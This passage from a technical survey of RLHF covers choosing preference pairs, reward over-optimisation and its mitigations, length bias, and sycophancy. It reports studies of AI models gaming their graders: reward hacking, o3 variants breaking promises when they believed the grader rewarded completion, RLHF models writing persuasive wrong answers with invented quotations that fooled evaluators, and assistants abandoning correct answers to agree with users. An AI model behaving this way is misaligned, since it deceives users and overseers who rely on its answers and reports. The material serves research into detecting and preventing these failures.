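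The headline figure compares information-directed exploration with offline training, but only the step from online RLHF to information-directed exploration measures the value of choosing pairs. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs improved results further. The researchers plot the win rates as curves and do not give a number for the gain at each step. A developer who switched to online training and kept random pairs would get part of the saving without an ensemble.

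A simulator, rather than people, supplied the preference labels in these experiments. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements scored each response, and the program drew a winner at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, so its preferences are not trivial to learn. But its labels contain no errors from fatigue or misread questions, and they follow exactly the formula that the reward model trained on them assumes. The same simulator was also used to judge the final win rates.

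Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels under the new method matching a billion offline labels. They fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended the curves. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve to 5,000 times as many labels as were tested. The projection is very sensitive to the curves' slopes. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, each doubling of labels under the new method must multiply the number of offline labels needed to match it by about 4.5. If the true factor were 3.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 235-fold.

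### Bayesian RLHF

Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They apply Laplace's method to the model's last layer, which has about 512 weights. The method measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The more gently it rises, the more uncertain the weights are, because other values would fit the comparisons almost as well. The result is a normal distribution over the weights, which gives an uncertainty for any pair of responses.

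Suppose one weight multiplies politeness and another multiplies the use of examples, and the comparisons so far determine the first to within 0.1 and the second to within 1. The difference between two responses' scores is then known to within 0.1 if they differ by one unit of politeness, but only to within 1 if they differ by one unit in their use of examples, so a label on the second pair is more informative. Real features are rarely so easy to name. The method takes little compute because it estimates uncertainty for only a few weights, but it treats the rest of the network as if it were certain.

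To choose a pair, the program draws one set of weights from the distribution and takes the response that scores highest under those weights. It then picks a second response using a weighted mix of how strong that response is and how uncertain the outcome of the comparison would be. A setting called α controls the mix, from only uncertainty at 0 to only strength at 1.

Cercola and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. PairRM, a ranking model, stood in for the labeller. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model with α at 0.5 had an accuracy of 0.597 on unseen pairs, compared with 0.561 when it learned from random pairs. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.022. All five values of α gave higher accuracy than random pairs, and the lowest accuracy among them was 0.577.

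A single run with 3,500 comparisons gave a larger lead, with an accuracy of 0.635 against 0.549 for random pairs. Two details make this result hard to interpret. The accuracy with random pairs was lower than with 1,400 comparisons, which suggests that chance strongly affected the results. The best value of α was also 1, so the most accurate version did not use uncertainty to choose the rival. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model is reasonably accurate. Guessing would score 0.5, so all the reward models were weak, and the study did not test whether better pairs led to better responses.

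The same approach also had a 44% lower final error, on average, than a PBO program on a standard mathematical test problem with two parameters.

### Choosing pairs for DPO

Active DPO adds a selection step to iterative DPO. In each round of *ActiveDPO* (2025), for example, a selection rule picks which pairs of the current policy's responses people will label.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether such selection is worthwhile. Their rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, measured by their average negative log-probability. It then keeps the pairs from these prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward. The second stage therefore favours pairs about which the policy is already confident, although the researchers describe the rule as uncertainty-based.

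The rule gave no consistent advantage over random pairs in tests on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, with AI judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random pair to be useful.

Selection did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability. Training it for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its average score on general tests by 9.55 points with one judge and 12.35 with another. The standard deviations were about 15 points because only some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the changes were +0.06 and −0.39 points. Stronger models showed much smaller differences. The study covers only one selection rule, so it does not rule out better ones.

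*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many rules on the same prompts. Thirty open models answered each prompt, a rule picked two answers, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

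| Rule for choosing the pair | After DPO, average of four tests | Reward model test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain contest | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best response in each of two random draws from the posterior | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best response in one draw, worst in another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One response from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

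Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. Seeking uncertainty did worse than choosing pairs at random for DPO and made no clear difference to the reward model. Double Thompson sampling, which takes the best response in each of two draws, belongs to the same family as the rules used in preferential Bayesian optimisation. Because it succeeded at finding good responses, it often paired two good ones, and DPO learned little from the contrast.

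The two rules that selected pairs with large gaps did far better. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Much of the gain was on AlpacaEval 2, which relies on an AI judge. On grade-school mathematics, the rule that takes the best and worst responses gained 0.055, compared with 0.024 for random pairs. The Qwen rule, which needs no labels because it treats the larger model's answer as better, did best after DPO. It was much less successful with IPO and SimPO, and for training a reward model.

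These findings seem to contradict those of Asghari and colleagues, who succeeded by asking about the most uncertain pairs. The difference may be due to how the answers are used. In their method, the answer about an uncertain pair improves the reward model, which is then used to select a high-scoring and a low-scoring response for the policy to learn from. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so the pair has to be both worth asking about and a good training example. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, but could not make it competitive.

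### Bonuses for exploring

Selection is limited to responses the policy has already written. Exploration bonuses change the training loss to make the policy more likely to write unfamiliar responses in the next round. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), or XPO, does this with a one-line change to online DPO, and compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier bonuses can fail to steer a policy towards uncertain responses when training includes a KL penalty.

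A newer bonus depends directly on which comparisons labellers have already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses. The size of the bonus depends on

√( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ )

where V is a matrix that adds up the vectors of past pairs. Suppose V starts at 1 in every direction, and labellers have compared 99 pairs that differ by one unit in the first direction and none that differ in the second. V is then 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A new pair that differs by one unit in the first direction gets 0.1, and one that differs by one unit in the second gets 1.

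The method, called DEPO, was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels. POPO in the table is an earlier bonus method.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.2% | 32.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 36.1% | 31.2% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 31.0% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 32.5% |

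The bonus improved on iterative DPO by about five points on AlpacaEval 2. GPQA scores fell in the second round under every method, but they fell least with DEPO. Doubling the bonus's weight lowered the win rate on a set of general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 91.2% of plain iterative DPO. DEPO also worked better when both responses came from the current policy than when one came from the reference model, as it does in XPO.

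### What selection costs

Selected questions can be harder to answer. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical or too different to compare easily. In their model, noise grows with an option's distance from the person's ideal. Suppose the ideal is at 1 on some scale and the noise setting is 1. With options at −0.1 and 0.1, the person picks the better one 57% of the time. This rises to 73% with options at −1 and 1, then falls back to 57% at −10 and 10. A selection rule that accounts for this avoids both extremes. Most simulated labellers answer every question instantly, so experiments that use them leave out the extra time and mistakes that hard pairs would cause.

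Selecting comparisons also skews the data. The first stage of the rule that Oh and colleagues tested adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. Developers need a separate random sample to measure a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, because its accuracy on deliberately chosen pairs is a poor guide. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of variety for the poor reward models trained on their Qwen pairs.

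Some skew is useful, however. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which only one question out of many provides any information about a certain feature. If there are 1,000 questions, random sampling picks that question 0.1% of the time. The paper's method, which minimises the largest prediction error, would pick it half the time. The method sets these proportions from the questions alone, before anyone has answered, so labellers can work through the whole set without waiting for a model to update between rounds, but it cannot adjust to surprising answers.

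The extra computation can outweigh the saving in labels. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer every prompt, and say that their method reduces the annotation needed but not the number of responses generated. This may be worthwhile when the labeller is a doctor or a lawyer, but may not be when it is another language model.

Finally, rules that seek uncertainty depend on accurate estimates of it. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores, so one ensemble member might score two responses 5 and 4 while another scores them 105 and 104. Both predict a 73% win rate, but the spread of the individual scores suggests great uncertainty. Measuring disagreement about win rates, as Asghari and colleagues do, avoids this problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) penalises scores that drift from zero and compares four ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles and the last-layer method. None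 was best in every test. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that leave the main network unchanged did much better when that network had already learned to score responses. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether better estimates lead to more useful comparisons, so a developer still has to test any selection rule against random pairs, using the same number of labels.

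## Optimising the learned reward too far

However carefully a developer chooses comparisons, they cover only some responses, and the reward model has to estimate scores for the rest. Some of these estimates are too high. Training makes overrated responses more common along with good ones, so the reward model overrates the policy's responses more than responses in general. If training goes on long enough, real quality can fall while the learned score still rises, which researchers call over-optimisation.

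### Why the errors grow with optimisation

Suppose a reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any high score is then error, so a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The highest-scoring of 4 responses has an average score of 1.46 and an average quality of 0.73. For the highest-scoring of 100, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77, so the gap between score and quality more than doubles.

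Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this effect alone cannot make quality fall. In the example, quality always rises by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, something else must happen, such as a pattern in the training data failing to hold outside it. If longer answers were better in every comparison, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, including ones far longer than any labeller saw.

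Comparisons leave a lot undetermined about how a reward model will score unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same comparisons of summaries, varying only the random seeds. At 3 billion parameters, the models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Reinforcement learning then widened the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

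### A large reward model in place of people

Using human judges to track the rise and fall of quality would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each small model, by best-of-n selection or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.

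One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado, but that answer had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions were erratic, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

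Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score was

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection,
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Under reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, so the gold score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at ln d = 2, where d is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55.

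| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.02 |

For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a developer can convert the peak into a number of attempts. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the divergence is d² = 6.25 and n is about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for n up to 60,000.

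Larger reward models delayed the decline. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of all sizes, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 403. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe level for one method is a poor guide to a safe level for the other.

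The experiment probably understates the problem. The gold model is closely related to the models trained on its labels, so they may share errors that people would notice. Its labels also contained no noise, and the experiment leaves out the mistakes that human labellers make.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the peak to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and gives no information about any others. A policy therefore cannot do better than pick the best of those 2M, and the expected quality of the best grows very slowly with their number. If σ is the standard deviation of quality,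 p the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt, and K the limit on KL divergence, the gain is at most

σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The limit on KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M and only 80.3% for the square root of M. The evidence for the square root of ln M was stronger with larger reward models. The theory predicts a plateau rather than a decline because it assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of the data. The researchers used no human labels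 and trained no policy. They only selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the gap in implicit reward reaches a fixed margin. They tried seven values of beta for each method and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

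Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When beta was small, most runs did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this than the other two methods. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

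Part of the cause may be that DPO tends to move probability to responses that nobody compared, as described earlier. DPO, IPO and SLiC all did this in a toy problem with a single comparison.

### A stronger penalty or an earlier stop

Raising beta keeps the policy closer to responses like those the labellers judged. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

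In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, a strong penalty (a beta of 0.2) was enough to eliminate over-optimisation, but it left the policy significantly worse than it could have been.

Early stopping avoids the need to guess the right beta, but it requires a measure of quality other than the score being optimised. For their offline baseline, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy after every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of prompts. DPO also needs win-rate tests, because Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate among models of the same size.

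### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble can reduce the score of a response that one reward model has overrated. Suppose five models score two responses:

| Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean favours the first response because of a single high score, while the two cautious rules favour the second.

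Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-n selection, with n up to 12,500, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single model, though the plain mean still led to over-optimisation. Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (beta = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three scoring layers did about as well as three separate models, while needing much less computation.

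Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models, taken either from the same pretraining run or from separate ones. A larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with one pretrained separately. The last option requires five pretraining runs, which few developers can afford.

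Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the training comparisons. Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries started leaving out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these habits high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the reward models' average score. That is the right policy if the models' errors cancel out, but an error they all share stays in the average.

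### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct shared errors if the labellers notice them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new round of labels restarts the curve with the same α and β. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds βd ln k to the gain in gold score. In the earlier example, covering d = 7.4 in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.48 to 2.50. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the formula is unreliable at short distances, and the researchers expect the benefit to stop growing beyond some number of rounds.

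Fresh labels alone may not be enough, since Asghari and colleagues also needed their affirmative nudge to prevent a collapse. Unlike the usual KL penalty, theirs pulled the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the starting model.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty works only if very high scores are rare enough under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

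Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of an error above t. A policy can copy the reference model except that, with probability 1/t, it produces a response with an error above t. Each of these rare responses adds at least t to the reward, so the average rises by at least 1. The table gives the KL divergence this requires, both for this case and for a light-tailed one where the chance of an error above t is e^−t.

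| t | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors become more extreme. Making the rare response more frequent or more extreme can raise the average reward without limit, with almost no penalty. True quality stays about the same as under the reference model, since these responses score highly only by mistake. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out these policies, though it can cause other problems where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares.

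If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Independence is a strong condition, and it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. If errors occur only among mediocre responses, the highest-scoring responses are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and optimising hard does not improve true quality.

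Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for Gao and colleagues' curves. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are related to quality, so that the responses reward models overrate most tend to be bad.

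### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In the cases so far, a policy can exploit a scoring error without representing what scores it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose behaviour depends on what they believe the grader rewards. Copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training were fine-tuned on invented documents. These described the grader as rewarding either honesty or task completion, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, a late version broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version,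 the figures were 40% and 24%.

Correcting a scoring error removes the incentive to exploit it, but a model that aims to please its grader may adapt to the corrected grader. As long as that grader rewards what people want, the model's responses look the same as those of a model that shares people's aims, so Højmark and colleagues had to change the models' beliefs to tell the two apart.

### Signs to monitor and how people can confirm them

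Developers cannot detect over-optimisation from the learned score, so they need other measurements during training. They can use a second model as the judge, but it should not have learned from the same comparisons. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a judge trained on the same data missed some declines that an independent one detected. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn that evaluation by models adds its own uncertainty unless developers check it against human judgements or results on real tasks.

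| Sign during training | Human check |
|---|---|
| The learned score rises but an independent judge's win rate levels off or falls | People compare responses from the current and earlier versions without knowing which is which |
| Reward models that used to agree rank the current responses differently | People judge the pairs on which the models disagree most |
| Lists, copied passages or some other feature become far more common than in the chosen responses | People compare answers with the same content, with and without the feature |
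| A few responses receive extreme scores | People read those responses in full |
| The KL divergence passes the level at which quality peaked in an earlier run | People repeat the comparison between versions before training continues |

The comparison between versions is the most direct test, and it should use prompts not used in training. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That is enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50% between two versions, but confirming a fall of 3 points would take several thousand comparisons.

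## When labellers reward length, confidence and agreement

A reward model can copy people's judgements accurately and still misdirect training, because people sometimes choose the worse response. They may mistake length for thoroughness or confidence for correctness, or favour an answer that agrees with what the user already thinks. Ensembles and fresh comparisons do little to correct these mistakes, because labellers show the same preference each time.

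### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer outputs. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogue with automatically generated labels.

The researchers sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each group before and after training. Suppose there are only two groups, short and long. Training raises the average reward from 0 to 0.1 for short answers and from 1 to 1.1 for long ones, and increases the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but only 0.1 of that gain, or 14%, comes from better answers of the same length.

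| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model: PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

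The 2% figure is rough, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

The fourth row is more surprising. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a chosen length, and the policy did about as well as one trained with the reward model. AI judges produced these win rates and may also favour length. But they chose the longest of eight ordinary responses less often, even though those responses were longer on average than the length-trained policy's on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to add descriptive detail to reach the target length.

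Labellers' preferences only partly explain the bias towards length. In all three datasets the longer response won only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Changes to the reinforcement learning step had mixed results. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the AI judges rated the shorter responses about as highly. On RLCD, a length penalty cut the average from 94 tokens to 72, but the responses won only 44% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. On the other two datasets, the same penalty prevented the reward from improving.

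### Corrections for length and their side effects

One response to length bias is to correct the evaluation. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method behind length-controlled win rates. A logistic regression models the judge's choices using the ability of the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Suppose the fitted log-odds of a win are 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from length. Removing the length term lowers the win rate from 73% to 60%. The correction can also remove credit for useful detail that made an answer longer.

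Correcting the training is harder. Developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward or add a length term to the DPO loss. When *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested both in iterative DPO, neither shortened responses much. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length, including for reward models trained to remove length bias. In one case, an attempted correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Length is one of several features that can bias reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also addresses paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

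Even a correction that works can cause a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. One plausible explanation is that caveats add tokens. At 4 points per 100 tokens, a 25-token caveat lowers the reward by one point.

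Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The trained policy may write responses unlike any in the test set, where the new bias shows up. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

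### Wrong answers that persuade

Convincing mistakes are much harder to detect than length, which a program can measure by counting tokens. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such mistakes more common. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

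The researchers trained two reward models for the questions. One learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare two models' answers. The reward for the programs depended on passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

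| | Questions, untimed judgements | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Each question had two options, so evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than chance. They made at least as much effort after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on questions both times and spending slightly longer on programs.

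Before RLHF, the model often undermined its wrong answers by contradicting itself or citing irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while an earlier attempt that evaluators had easily rejected passed 58.3%.

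However, these results may not apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims, though they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' mistakes were real, so the study still shows that a capable person can miss a small model's wrong answers in a short check. But it is weak evidence that properly implemented RLHF would produce more such answers.

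*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's view whether or not it is right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2). The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed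 to have written it.

These assistants are now old, but the study also examined the comparisons behind such behaviour. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then predicted the labellers' choices from these features and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

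Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response labellers preferred. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful responses, so they rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and gave the reward model used for Claude 2 different replies to a user who held each one. The model gave a persuasive reply that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because a related reward model had selected each agreeing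 reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

Optimising against the same reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, though it was already somewhat sycophantic when this stage began.

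Newer evidence links one form of sycophancy, abandoning an answer when the user objects, to the training that follows pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned their answers, but every version with later training did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later training includes imitating example answers, so preference comparisons may not be the only cause.

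### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove exactly when the best policy for a reward agrees with a false belief more often than the reference model does. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the user. In RLHF, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. The new rate of agreement is therefore the average of A × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of A, leaves

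change in agreement = Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

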